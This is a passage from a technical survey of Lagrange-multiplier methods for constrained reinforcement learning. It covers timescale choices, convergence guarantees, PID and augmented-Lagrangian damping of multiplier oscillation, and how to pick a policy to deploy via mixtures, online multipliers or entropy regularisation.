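*Why Dedicated Critics* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) provides the first theoretical analysis of the choice between a mixed critic and dedicated critics. It proves that changing multipliers bias a mixed critic but not dedicated ones. In simulated power systems with several constraints, the method met the limits with dedicated critics but failed to with a mixed critic. The test covers only one kind of application, but the mechanism is general. It should matter more with several constraints, because a change in any of the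 multipliers can move the mixed critic's target. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate critics for the same reason.

Tessler and colleagues use a mixed critic and still prove convergence. Their proof assumes that λ changes ever more slowly relative to the critic, so the critic's lag behind λ vanishes in the limit. The lag can persist in practice because training runs are finite and often use constant learning rates. Dedicated critics are the safer default, but they require one more network per constraint.

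### Whether the policy or the multiplier should move faster

Many convergence proofs use step sizes that shrink over time at different rates. Let a_k be the slower variable's step size in round k and b_k the faster one's. The proofs usually require a_k and b_k each to sum to infinity, so that neither variable stops too early, and their squares to have finite sums, so that noise averages out. They also usually require a_k/b_k to go to zero. Eventually the slow variable barely changes between fast updates, so the fast variable has almost settled by the time the slow one has changed much.

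The derivation of the update suggests changing λ slowly, because the cost is a subgradient of g only if the policy maximises the Lagrangian at the current λ, and the policy needs time to adjust to each new λ. Paternain and colleagues observe that algorithms of this kind in effect solve the dual problem. Panda and Bhatnagar trace the approach to Borkar's algorithm and put λ on the slowest of three timescales. Tessler and colleagues also update λ slowest, with the critic fastest and the policy in between.

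Csaba Szepesvári objects in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that only the slower variable is sure to converge, so the policy should be the slow one. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the constraint required taking the first action with probability at least 1/2, though it was otherwise undesirable. The slow variable had step size 1/k and the fast one 1/√k. When the policy was slow, the probability converged to 1/2. When λ was slow, λ converged, but the probability kept swinging between 0 and 1.

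The two-action example behaves the same way. If λ changes slowly, the policy has time to reach p = 1 whenever λ is below 1 and p = 0 whenever λ is above 1. Smaller steps in λ bring it closer to 1 but don't bring p any closer to 0.4.

Now suppose that λ is fast and has a cap of 5. While p is above 0.4, λ rises to 5, and while p is below 0.4, λ falls to 0. The slowly changing policy therefore follows the gradient of

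J_R − 5 max(0, J_C − d),

which is the hinge penalty with a fixed weight of 5. Its maximum is at p = 0.4, and p settles there as the steps shrink. Making the policy slow thus turns the primal-dual method into a way of maximising an exact penalty. It therefore inherits the hinge's uneven updates as well as its maximiser. Szepesvári's own simulation oscillated and converged slowly even with the policy as the slow variable, and the post acknowledges that a complete analysis of the approach was missing.

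### What the slow-multiplier guarantees cover

According to Panda and Bhatnagar, Borkar proved convergence for policies stored as a table, with long-run average costs and an unlimited number of steps. Tessler and colleagues state a broader result in their Theorem 1, that the policy and λ together converge to a local saddle point, a pair at which no small change to either one alone improves its objective. They assume step sizes as above, bounded noise and iterates that stay within a fixed region.

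Szepesvári's simulation looks like a counterexample to this theorem, whose proof relies on a textbook argument that also requires the policy's resting point to change continuously with λ. In the two-action example, the resting point jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 at λ = 1, so the argument fails at the value that λ approaches. In the earlier example, where the agent chooses a speed a with reward √a and cost a, the resting point 1/(4λ²) is continuous, and a slowly changing multiplier brings the policy to the right speed.

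The disagreement therefore depends on whether policies tie for optimal at λ*. With finitely many states and actions, they tie whenever the limit forces the agent to randomise, so Szepesvári is right in that case. Robots with continuous actions may often be closer to the case without ties, which would explain why slowly updated multipliers work as well as they do.

Even when training converges, the policy may be poor or unsafe. Tessler and colleagues prove that the final policy meets the limit if every local minimum of the cost also meets it. This condition is plausible for a limit on torque, since a robot can always reduce its torque to zero. Their theorem for policies that learn from the discounted cost requires the local minima of that cost to meet the original limit. Neither theorem guarantees that the policy earns the highest return possible within the limit.

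In experiments with six robots, the limit on average torque was 25%, and three of the robots ended slightly above it, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the adaptive method returned 1,547 at 26.7% torque, while a fixed weight of 0.1 met the limit but returned about zero. On Walker2d, a walking robot, training with no penalty used 24.6% torque and returned 3,364, against 592 for the adaptive method. The limit barely constrained that robot, so the adaptive run had probably settled on a poor local solution.

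Panda and Bhatnagar give a finite-sample guarantee, again with a slow multiplier. Their algorithm reaches a policy at which the squared gradient of the Lagrangian is at most ε, and the number of samples it needs grows roughly as ε^−2.5. A small gradient is little evidence that the policy is safe, because at λ = 1 in the two-action example the gradient is zero for every policy, including always going fast.

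### Guarantees for averages over a finite run

Other results cover the case where the policy and λ change at comparable speeds, but they do not guarantee that either converges. Like the bounds above for exact maximisation, they apply to the average over all the policies produced during training.

Mondal and Aggarwal make both step sizes proportional to 1/√K. For policies such as neural networks, they prove that the average shortfall in return and the average violation are at most ε, plus a term for what the network can't represent. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The best earlier bound for such policies was 1/ε⁴, and no algorithm can do better than 1/ε². But the new bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁷, which is 10¹⁴ for γ = 0.99, so it describes how the error shrinks but can't be used to decide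 how long to train.

Other results concern agents that learn while they work and never restart. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) defines regret as the reward lost over T steps compared with the best feasible policy, and cumulative violation as the total excess cost over those steps. For a primal-dual method with general policies, both grow roughly as T^(4/5). Average regret and violation per step therefore shrink roughly as T^(−1/5), so halving them takes about 32 times as many steps. When there are finitely many states and actions, methods that estimate the transition probabilities do better, with regret of about √T and no cumulative violation. These results assume that the agent eventually visits every part of the environment under any policy.

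In cumulative violation, safe steps cancel unsafe ones. In the two-action example with η = 0.3, it equals λ/η and so never exceeds 3.8, however long training runs, even though the agent breaks the limit in two of every five rounds. Such canceling is acceptable when the cost is energy or money, which the agent can save later, but much less acceptable when the cost is injuries.

One of the most recent guarantees is the main theorem of *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, published in October 2026. The state is a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations. The algorithm starts with λ = 0 and a policy that picks all actions equally often. In each round, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η_1 Q), where Q is the estimated future total of r − λc after that action, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It then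 applies the basic update to λ, with the cap 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

The theorem needs three assumptions besides finite sets of states, actions and observations. First, some policy must satisfy the limit with a known margin. Second, the algorithm must have estimates of Q and of the cost whose expected error is at most δ_est for every policy it encounters. Third, if two agents with different beliefs about the state take the same action and see the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least a factor of 1 − κ, for some κ > 0, so that old information matters less over time.

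Under these assumptions, the average shortfall in return and the average violation each have a bound with three parts: one that shrinks as 1/√K, one proportional to δ_est, and one that reflects the limited memory. The researchers tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 gridworld with five possible observations, using exact estimates. Both errors approached a value near zero, and longer windows made that value smaller.

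Keeping the memory term small requires a long window when the agent looks far ahead. For any policy, the error in return or cost is at most 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.5, a window of l = 10 still allows an error of about 20, out of a largest possible total of 100. With four actions and five observations, there are about 50 trillion such windows, and the policy needs a separate set of probabilities for each. The guarantee is therefore practical only for small problems or short horizons.

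The paper also states that its bounds do not guarantee safety in any single round and do not cover the final policy. A designer who wants to rely on the average guarantee has to deploy a random mixture of all the policies produced during training, or change the algorithm so that the last policy converges.

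## Damping oscillation and overshoot in the multiplier

Under the basic update, λ rises whenever the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. λ therefore peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The remaining penalty pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls while the cost stays there, and the cycle repeats. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, by Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel, shows this pattern in the training of a simulated four-legged robot, where λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. In control engineering, such a lag is a sign of a badly tuned integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error.

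### A weight on a spring

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained the swings in the 1980s by treating training as continuous motion. To minimise f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, let x move downhill on the Lagrangian while λ accumulates the violation. With a prime for the rate of change over training time,

x' = −∇f − λ∇g

λ' = αg,

where α is the speed of the multiplier. For a policy with weights x, f is −J_R and g is J_C − d. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

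x'' + Ax' + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x back towards the constraint, and the matrix A, the curvature of the Lagrangian, acts as friction. The total energy, |x'|²/2 + αg²/2, changes at the rate −x'·Ax'. If A is positive definite, there is friction in every direction. If x also stays bounded, the motion dies out and x ends up satisfying the constraint.

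For example, minimise x²/2 subject to x = 1. Taking 1 − x as the violation, the optimal multiplier is 1 and the equations are

x' = −x + λ

λ' = α(1 − x).

Together they give x'' + x' + α(x − 1) = 0. Solutions in which x − 1 is proportional to e^(st) require

s² + s + α = 0.

The roots are real for α up to 1/4, so x approaches 1 without oscillating. At α = 4 they are about −0.5 ± 1.94i. Starting from x = 0 and λ = 0, x first reaches 1 at time 0.94. By then λ is 2.25, more than twice its optimal value, and x keeps rising until it peaks at 1.44.

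For every α above 1/4, the oscillations shrink at the same rate, e^(−t/2). Updating the multiplier faster therefore makes them more frequent but doesn't make them die out sooner.

The two-action example has no damping, because reward and cost are both linear in p. If the policy follows the gradient in small steps, p' = 1 − λ and λ' = α(p − 0.4), so p oscillates around 0.4 indefinitely. Platt and Barr had the same problem when they used their method to recover a codeword from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, and the system oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty.

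How much damping a real training run has depends on the two step sizes. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, analyses a policy with one parameter, where a is the curvature of the return and c is the change in cost per unit of the parameter. With step size η for the policy and α for the multiplier, the loop oscillates when

α/η > a²/(4c²).

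The convergence proofs with a slow multiplier assume that α/η is small. Baelde found ratios of 117 to 167 in the default settings of three widely used codebases, though these are upper bounds on the effective ratio. If a and c were both 1, a ratio of 117 would make each swing about 86% as large as the previous swing in the opposite direction. Nobody knows a and c for a large network in advance, but the defaults clearly favour a fast response over damping.

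### A term for the current violation

The remedy is to let λ depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated one. A term β(1 − x) in λ contributes −βx' to its rate of change, so the example becomes

λ' = α(1 − x) − βx'

s² + (1 + β)s + α = 0.

The new term adds friction. At α = 4, setting β = 3 gives a double root at s = −2. This is critical damping, the least friction that prevents oscillation. From the same start, x now approaches 1 without crossing it, and λ peaks at 1.14 instead of 2.25. The error shrinks roughly as e^(−2t). Slowing the multiplier to α = 1/4 instead would also stop the oscillation, but the error would shrink at a quarter of that rate.

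With many weights, the extra friction is β∇g∇gᵀ, which acts only along the direction that changes the cost. In the two-action example, α = 1 and β = 2 give critical damping, so p settles at 0.4, the best feasible policy, and λ settles at 1. The damping works only if the policy changes gradually. An agent that jumps to the best action for each new λ still alternates between always choosing fast and always choosing slow.

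### The PID rule line by line

Stooke and colleagues use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in industry that combines the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. After each batch of episodes, the rule runs five steps:

1. Compute the excess, Δ = J_C − d.
2. Compute the rise in cost since the last round, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev).
3. Update the running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
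4. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store J_C as J_prev for the next round.

K_P, K_I and K_D are non-negative constants called gains. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is the basic update with step size K_I.

The proportional term, K_P Δ, damps the oscillation. It raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes that increase as the cost falls back to the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 25, K_P = 0.1, K_I = K_D = 0.01, and the running total of Δ is 50. If the cost then rises from 30 to 35, the proportional, integral and derivative terms give λ = 1 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 1.65. If the cost next falls to 26, λ drops to 0.1 + 0.61 = 0.71, whereas the basic update would have raised λ from 0.60 to 0.61.

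The integral term, K_I I, holds λ at the right level once the excess is zero. Without it, a positive λ would require a permanent violation. In the two-action example with K_P = 10 alone, p settles at 0.5 because the necessary λ of 1 requires an excess of 0.1.

The derivative term, K_D ∂, can raise λ while the cost is still under the limit but climbing towards it. Because ∂ is projected at zero, a falling cost does not reduce the penalty through this term. Projecting I at zero prevents a long safe period from building up a negative total that would delay the response to the next violation. Projecting λ at zero prevents it from becoming negative when the cost is far below the limit, which would reward the agent for incurring cost.

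Proportional and derivative terms respond directly to noise in the measured cost, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both. They use a running average for the proportional term, with a weight of only 5% on each new measurement, and compute the derivative from costs 15 rounds apart.

### Making λ independent of reward units

Because λ* depends on the units of reward, a designer who multiplies every reward by 10 must do the same to all three gains and the starting value to get the same behaviour. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by scaling the cost gradient. Let u = λ/(1 + λ) and let w be the ratio of the gradients' lengths, |∇J_R|/|∇J_C|. The policy then moves in the direction

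(1 − u)∇J_R − uw∇J_C.

At λ = 1, reward and cost contribute equally to the update. At a constrained optimum where the limit binds, the two contributions must cancel, so their lengths must be equal. This happens only when u = 1/2, so the optimal λ in this scaled update is 1 regardless of the units. If rewards are 10 times larger, w is too, and the direction of the update at a given λ doesn't change.

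The scaling also helps within a single run, since the relative sizes of the two gradients can change as the agent learns. The researchers smooth w as well, because they can only estimate the gradients from sampled episodes.

### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues added PID control to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks. A simple robot had to reach goals with a cost limit of 25, and a wheeled robot had to press buttons with a limit of 50. A four-legged robot with 12 joints did both tasks, with a limit of 50 for goals and mostly 200 for buttons. The researchers varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P set to 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting.

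To compare safety during training, they added up the excess over all rounds, counting rounds under the limit as zero so that safe rounds couldn't cancel unsafe ones. By this measure, proportional control improved safety on all four tasks at most values of K_I below 0.1. On the four-legged robot's goal task, it also reached combinations of high return and low violation that the basic update did not reach at any K_I. Each setting had only four runs, but the results were consistent across robots and gains, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

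Raising K_I without a proportional term also removed the oscillations in cost. This is consistent with the spring model, because the pull of the spring grows with α, so a given push from reward learning moves the cost less far. The higher K_I also lowered the return. At K_I = 0.1, an excess of 30 raises λ by 3 in one round, which takes the weight on cost from 0 to 0.75. In the recorded runs, the weight jumped between its extremes, so in many rounds the agent learned almost nothing about reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent kept learning its task.

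In separate runs, derivative control removed the remaining overshoot. When the researchers loosened a limit during training, for instance from 10 to 35, derivative control also slowed the rise in cost, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

To test gradient scaling, the researchers multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without gradient scaling, multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the gains by 10, and the three training runs differed greatly. With it, their costs, returns and multipliers were nearly identical.

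### Why momentum makes the swings worse

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, ask whether ordinary optimisers could stabilise λ instead. Many such optimisers use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. They prove that applying momentum to λ is a form of proportional-integral control, and that positive momentum gives a negative proportional gain. For the most basic form of momentum, with step size α and the common momentum value 0.9, this gain is −90α. A negative gain removes damping, so λ rises faster when the violation is shrinking.

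The νPI rule drops the derivative term and applies the proportional term to a running average of the violation. Like PID, it can lower λ while the cost is still over the limit, when the basic update would raise it. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and no averaging, this happens whenever the excess shrinks by more than about 9% in a round.

The experiments are in supervised learning. In a task that required removing 70% of the connections in chosen layers of an image classifier, the basic update overshot the target by 5 to 28 percentage points, depending on the layer. νPI came within 2 points of the target on every layer, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. On a fairness task with 10 constraints, the basic update already performed well, and νPI without averaging was unstable because it amplified noise in the constraints. With heavy averaging, νPI reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared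 with 89% for the basic update, with about the same final violation.

Sohrabi and colleagues recommend tuning the method by starting with a large proportional gain, then trying integral gains around a step size that works for the basic update. When the proportional gain was too large, the constraint was slightly violated at the end of training. The extra settings to tune are a drawback of the method, as Belouadah and colleagues point out for PID.

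### What the quadratic term adds

The augmented Lagrangian, which can close a duality gap, also damps oscillation. Adding (c/2)(1 − x)² to the objective of the worked example changes the motion of x to

x' = −x + λ + c(1 − x),

which leads to s² + (1 + c)s + α = 0. This is the same equation as before, with c in place of β. The policy update uses λ plus c times the current violation, which is what a proportional term would produce.

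*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that proportional-integral control of the multiplier matches the augmented Lagrangian method exactly for equality constraints, given suitable starting values and one policy step per multiplier update. For inequality constraints, such as a cost limit, the two methods can follow different paths but have the same stable end points. This result gives proportional-integral control a local convergence guarantee that it had lacked. Near a solution that meets standard regularity conditions, it converges if the gain is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, even where the ordinary Lagrangian is not locally convex.

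Too much damping can slow convergence. At α = 4 and c = 99, the roots of the example are about −0.04 and −100. Because of the first root, x takes about 25 units of time to cut its remaining error to a third, and the second forces the policy to take very small steps. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the imbalance between the roots, called ill-conditioning, grows without bound as the gain increases.

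The classical augmented method uses the same number for the quadratic coefficient and the multiplier's step size. With α = c, the characteristic equation factors into (s + 1)(s + c) = 0, so the example never oscillates. The designer has one setting instead of two, but raising it to add damping also speeds up λ.

The equivalence fails if the policy takes several steps while λ stays fixed. From the second step on, a proportional-integral controller still uses the old violation, whereas the augmented Lagrangian recalculates its penalty. PPO normally takes several steps per batch, and did so in the 2020 experiments, so the convergence guarantee doesn't strictly apply to those experiments. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented method in such cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safe-RL version,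 APPO, which adds the quadratic penalty to PPO and updates the multiplier with a closed formula.

### Estimating the disturbance

A PID controller with constant gains may suit one stage of training or one task better than another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything other than λ that changes the cost, including reward learning and noise, as a single disturbance. An observer keeps a running estimate of this disturbance from recent costs, updated at speed ω, so that λ can cancel it.

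The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target path y, which starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to d. If the cost starts at 60 with a limit of 25, the controller initially tolerates the violation. Early violations therefore don't build up a large λ that later overshoots. The resulting rule is

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(J_C − y) + (k_d + ω)(J_C' − y') + ωk_p × (accumulated J_C − y) − y'',

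where k_p and k_d are gains. The printed pseudocode has k_p instead of k_d in the derivative gain, so anyone implementing the method should check this line against the derivation.

If y is fixed at d, the rule becomes PID with K_P = k_p + ωk_d, K_I = ωk_p and K_D = k_d + ω. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe PID and the basic update as special cases. The algebra is correct, but the basic update requires k_d = −ω, and their stability theorem assumes that k_d is positive. The theorem also applies to a simplified model in which λ directly changes the acceleration of the cost, so it does not prove that a neural network policy will converge.

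The experiments compared ADRC with the basic update and PID on simulated robots, using four standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO, TD3 and DDPG). The two tasks were pushing an object with a car and driving a racing car to goals. The table shows the percentage of training during which the cost was over the limit of 25.

| Algorithm and task | Basic update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing | 68 | 62 | 42 |
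| PPO, racing | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, pushing | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, racing | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| TD3, pushing | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, racing | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| DDPG, pushing | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, racing | 71 | 72 | 68 |

ADRC had the lowest rate in every row, though its advantage in the last two racing rows is within the variation between runs. With PPO on the racing task, ADRC's average cost during training was 30, still over the limit, compared with 49 for PID and 54 for the basic update. In tests of final policies on a simulated swimmer, ADRC with PPO lowered the violation rate from 28% to 14%, while the average reward fell from 30.1 to 29.4.

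The comparison with PID may overstate ADRC's advantage. All methods kept one set of gains across tasks, but ADRC also adjusted ω during training. ADRC's results also depend on its gains, with a violation rate on the racing task with PPO of 20% at k_p = 0.01 and 70% at k_p = 1. Removing the target path raised the rate from 33% to 65%, so much of the improvement comes from changing the target rather than from the observer. A designer could add a similar path to an ordinary PID rule.

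### Choosing λ afresh in each round

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November, do without a multiplier step size. The obvious alternative, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian for the current policy, jumps between 0 and the cap as the cost crosses the limit. They smooth this jump so that, between 0 and the cap,

λ = b(J_C + m − d).

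Here b is a constant and m is another average of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty. Since m depends on λ, a short numerical search finds the solution. λ can become positive before the policy reaches the limit, and it does not accumulate past violations that must later be offset.

Without an integral term, the formula gives λ = bm when the cost equals the limit, which is correct only if b equals λ*/m. Otherwise the policy settles away from the constrained optimum. Yu and colleagues prove exact optimality under this condition and bound the error otherwise. On HASARD, a set of tasks with first-person camera images, the method earned a higher average reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost limit.

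### When the environment has a rhythm of its own

Damping may not be enough if the environment changes in a regular cycle. Baelde studies an advertising system whose bids buy different amounts of traffic at night and in the evening. The policy learns from a cost critic, which lags behind these changes, while λ responds to measured spending. If the gap between the critic's estimate and measured spending varies periodically at about twice the loop's natural frequency, it amplifies the oscillation.

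In one simulated test, λ locked into such an oscillation in 29 of 50 runs with the basic update and in 2 of 50 with a proportional term, but most of the loss in return remained. Using the critic's estimate for both updates roughly halved the loss. But any constant bias in the critic then shifts the limit the agent actually meets, so the designer has to check the estimate against measured costs and correct the target.

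### Diagnosing a training run

| Symptom | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ swing regularly, with λ about a quarter of a cycle behind | Too little damping | Raise K_P, or add a quadratic penalty |
| Cost falls far below the limit after early violations, and return drops | The running total has grown too large | Raise K_P, lower K_I, or tighten the limit gradually |
| λ jumps between very low and very high values, and return stays low | K_I is too large, or K_P is amplifying noise | Lower K_I, smooth the measured cost, or use larger batches |
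| Cost approaches the limit very slowly after an increase in K_P | Too much damping | Lower K_P or raise K_I |
| Cost settles steadily above the limit | No integral term, or a cap on λ that is too low | Set K_I above zero, or raise the cap |
| Cost rises quickly from below and overshoots the limit | λ reacts only after the violation | Add a smoothed derivative term |
| Gains stop working when the reward scale changes | λ* has changed with the units | Scale the cost gradient by w |
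| Swings follow a daily or other regular cycle | The critic lags behind the measured cost | Use one cost estimate for both updates and correct its bias |

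## Choosing the policy to deploy when training does not settle

Engineers normally deploy the last policy from training, but the guarantees for the basic update cover only averages over all the policies that training produced. In the five-step cycle, the last policy either always goes fast or always goes slow. Damping can remove such a cycle, but the right gains are hard to choose in advance, so the policy may still be oscillating when training stops.

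*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes average-iterate convergence, in which the averages of the occupancy measures and multipliers approach a solution, from last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy and multiplier approach one. The researchers used ordinary gradient updates to train a simulated walking robot to keep its height below a limit. Within a single run, the robot switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The learning curve averaged over several runs looked stable, so a designer who checks only that curve would miss this switching.

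### How violations cancel

In the five-step cycle, the safe rounds exactly offset the unsafe ones. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, discuss this effect under the name of error cancellation. They distinguish a weak and a strong total over K rounds:

weak violation = sum over k of (J_C(π_k) − d)

strong violation = sum over k of max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

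In the example with η = 0.3, the weak total is the cumulative violation, which never exceeds 3.8. The strong total is about 240 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing by an average of 0.24 per round.

Müller and colleagues point out that driving too cautiously in one episode does not undo a crash in the previous one. Cancellation during training is harmless if the agent learns in a simulator, but an agent that learns on a real road needs a small strong total. A strong total of S also limits how often serious violations happen, because at most S/ε rounds can exceed the limit by ε or more. In the example, S is 240 and ε is 0.6, so at most 400 of the 1,000 rounds can exceed the limit by that much, and the agent goes fast in about that many.

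Müller and colleagues tested the basic method on small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward and constraint conflict, because they rarely do when drawn at random. The method kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. A larger learning rate made it oscillate faster but did not change the size of the oscillations.

### Deploying a random mixture

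The guarantees about training averages also hold in deployment if the designer saves every policy and draws one at random for each episode, because the expected return and cost of this mixture equal the averages over training. In the five-step cycle, the designer draws a fast policy 40% of the time, so the mixture has the same expected return and cost as p = 0.4.

The agent has to keep the drawn policy for the whole episode, for the same reason that the robot with two gates had to flip its coin only once. The designer also has to redraw for each episode. In the two-action example, if a company drew only once for each robot, 40% of its robots would always exceed the limit.

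Even with correct draws, one episode can be far from the average. Suppose 40% of the policies from training average 55 unsafe steps per episode and the rest average 5. The mixture averages 25 and meets the limit, but the robot follows one of the less safe policies in two episodes out of five. Lu and colleagues consider such a mixture unsuitable for safety-critical uses because any single policy in it may violate the constraints significantly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests that controlled pseudorandom numbers could make the draws reproducible, though this would not settle who is accountable.

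Storage is the other drawback. A network with a million weights takes about 4 megabytes, so 10,000 saved policies take 40 gigabytes. The deployed mixture can be much smaller. Once the return and cost of each saved policy have been measured, choosing the best mixing weights is a linear program with two constraints, that the weights add up to 1 and that the average cost is at most d. Some optimal mixture therefore uses at most two policies, or m + 1 if there are m cost limits. The measurements have to be accurate, because a search through thousands of noisy estimates tends to pick policies that look safe only because their costs were underestimated.

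Averaging the networks' weights instead does not work. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that the theory is about averaging policies, not their parameters, and that finding a single network equivalent to the mixture is itself difficult. Moskovitz and colleagues tried averaging in a two-state problem where the agent may take the rewarded action at most half the time. The average converged when the policy was stored as a table, but averaging a neural network's parameters failed.

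### Keeping the multiplier running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating λ after training and let it choose the behaviour. The agent treats λ as part of the state, alongside its position or speed. Training has three steps:

1. Draw states and values of λ from the ranges that the agent may meet.
2. Compute the reward r − λ(c − d) for each step.
3. Train a policy π(a|s, λ) on this reward with any standard algorithm.

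The multiplier does not follow the cost during training. The result is a single network that, ideally, gives the best policy for every λ. In deployment, the agent repeats a short loop:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Follow π(a|s, λ) for T_0 steps.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η × (average cost over those steps − d)), and return to step 2.

Here d is a limit on the long-run average cost per step. The theorem assumes that some policy keeps every long-run average cost strictly below its limit, that the cost of any step differs from its limit by at most B, and that T_0 steps give an unbiased estimate of each policy's long-run average cost. Under these assumptions, the average cost of the agent's actual run ends up at or below d with probability one, and the expected long-run return is at least P* − ηB²/2.

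The theorem guarantees feasibility within one run, whereas a mixture guarantees it only on average over the draws. The single-run guarantee holds because λ adds up past excesses, so large excesses raise it until the agent switches to a safer policy.

In the two-action example, the total excess stays between 3.0 and 3.8 once the cycle has begun. Starting λ at 1.08 instead of 0 avoids the six early violations and keeps the total excess between −0.6 and 0.2. A policy that goes fast with probability 0.4, independently at each decision, does not adjust for past excess, and after 1,000 decisions its total excess typically differs from zero by about 15.

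The bound on the return comes from squaring the update rule, as for the basic method. In the example, B is 0.6 and ηB²/2 is 0.054, although the long-run loss is zero. With m constraints, each with an excess of up to B, the squaring argument gives ηmB²/2, so the printed bound seems to lack a factor of m.

An engineer could also leave an ordinary primal-dual algorithm running after deployment, but it reacts late because it has to relearn the policy each time λ crosses a critical value. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulation of the monitoring problem, λ crossed a critical value after about 382,000 batches of ten steps. The policy with λ as an input switched at once, while the ordinary method did not switch until about batch 390,000.

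In a larger experiment, an agent moved in a 10 × 10 square and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. The researchers trained the policy for a million iterations. When they set the multiplier of one region to 5 and the others to 0, the agent headed for that region. They then ran 100 trials of 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers after every step with η = 0.01. All 100 trials met all four requirements, and the agent spent well over the minimum time in most regions. Updating after every step gives biased estimates, because the agent's position still depends on earlier multipliers, so the method worked here outside the conditions of the theorem. But the requirements left half of the agent's time unassigned, and the task had no other reward, so the experiment tested feasibility and not the bound on the return.

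Updating the multiplier during deployment requires reliable cost measurements for as long as the system operates. If a faulty sensor always reads zero cost, λ falls to 0 and the agent goes fast every time. The network also has to perform well over a range of λ, which is harder than learning a single policy.

### Adding entropy to the objective

The remaining remedy changes the training so that the last policy converges. The basic update cycles because the best policy jumps at λ = 1. A small reward for randomness removes the jump. The entropy of a policy in the two-action example is

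H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0 for a deterministic policy and largest at p = 0.5. With weight τ = 0.1, the agent maximises

p − λ(p − 0.4) + 0.1 H(p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − λ = 0.1 ln(p/(1 − p)), and solving for p gives a logistic function of (1 − λ)/0.1:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/0.1)).

The policy now changes smoothly with λ, and each λ has exactly one best policy. p equals 0.4 at λ* = 1 + 0.1 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 1.04. If λ starts at 0 and η = 0.3, the values of p in the first ten rounds are 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.94, 0.77, 0.52, 0.43, 0.41 and 0.40. Near the solution, each round reduces the error in λ to 28% of its previous size. The agent still breaks the limit while λ is rising, but the violations shrink toward zero.

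The step size η has to be small enough for the entropy weight τ. Near p = 0.4, a small change in λ changes p by −0.24/τ times that change, so the update converges only if η is below about 8.3τ. With η = 0.3, the swings come back when τ falls below about 0.036.

Entropy leaves the example's return unchanged because p = 0.4 is the only policy that uses exactly the allowed cost. Usually it lowers the return. With the medium action added again (reward 0.8, cost 0.5) and a limit of 0.5, the best policy always chooses medium and returns 0.8. With τ = 0.1, the agent chooses medium 91% of the time and divides the rest equally between fast and slow, which meets the limit but returns only 0.773. In general, the loss is at most τ ln A/(1 − γ), where A is the number of actions, because the entropy bonus cannot exceed that amount.

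Adding entropy also ensures that λ* determines a single policy, which it may not do alone. Lu and colleagues rely on this in their algorithm, which first finds λ and then trains a fresh policy at that fixed value to deploy. This policy is more sensitive to errors in λ when τ is small. In the two-action example, an error of 0.01 in λ shifts p by about 0.02 when τ = 0.1, but when τ = 0.01 it moves p from 0.4 to either 0.20 or 0.64.

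### Regularising the multiplier as well

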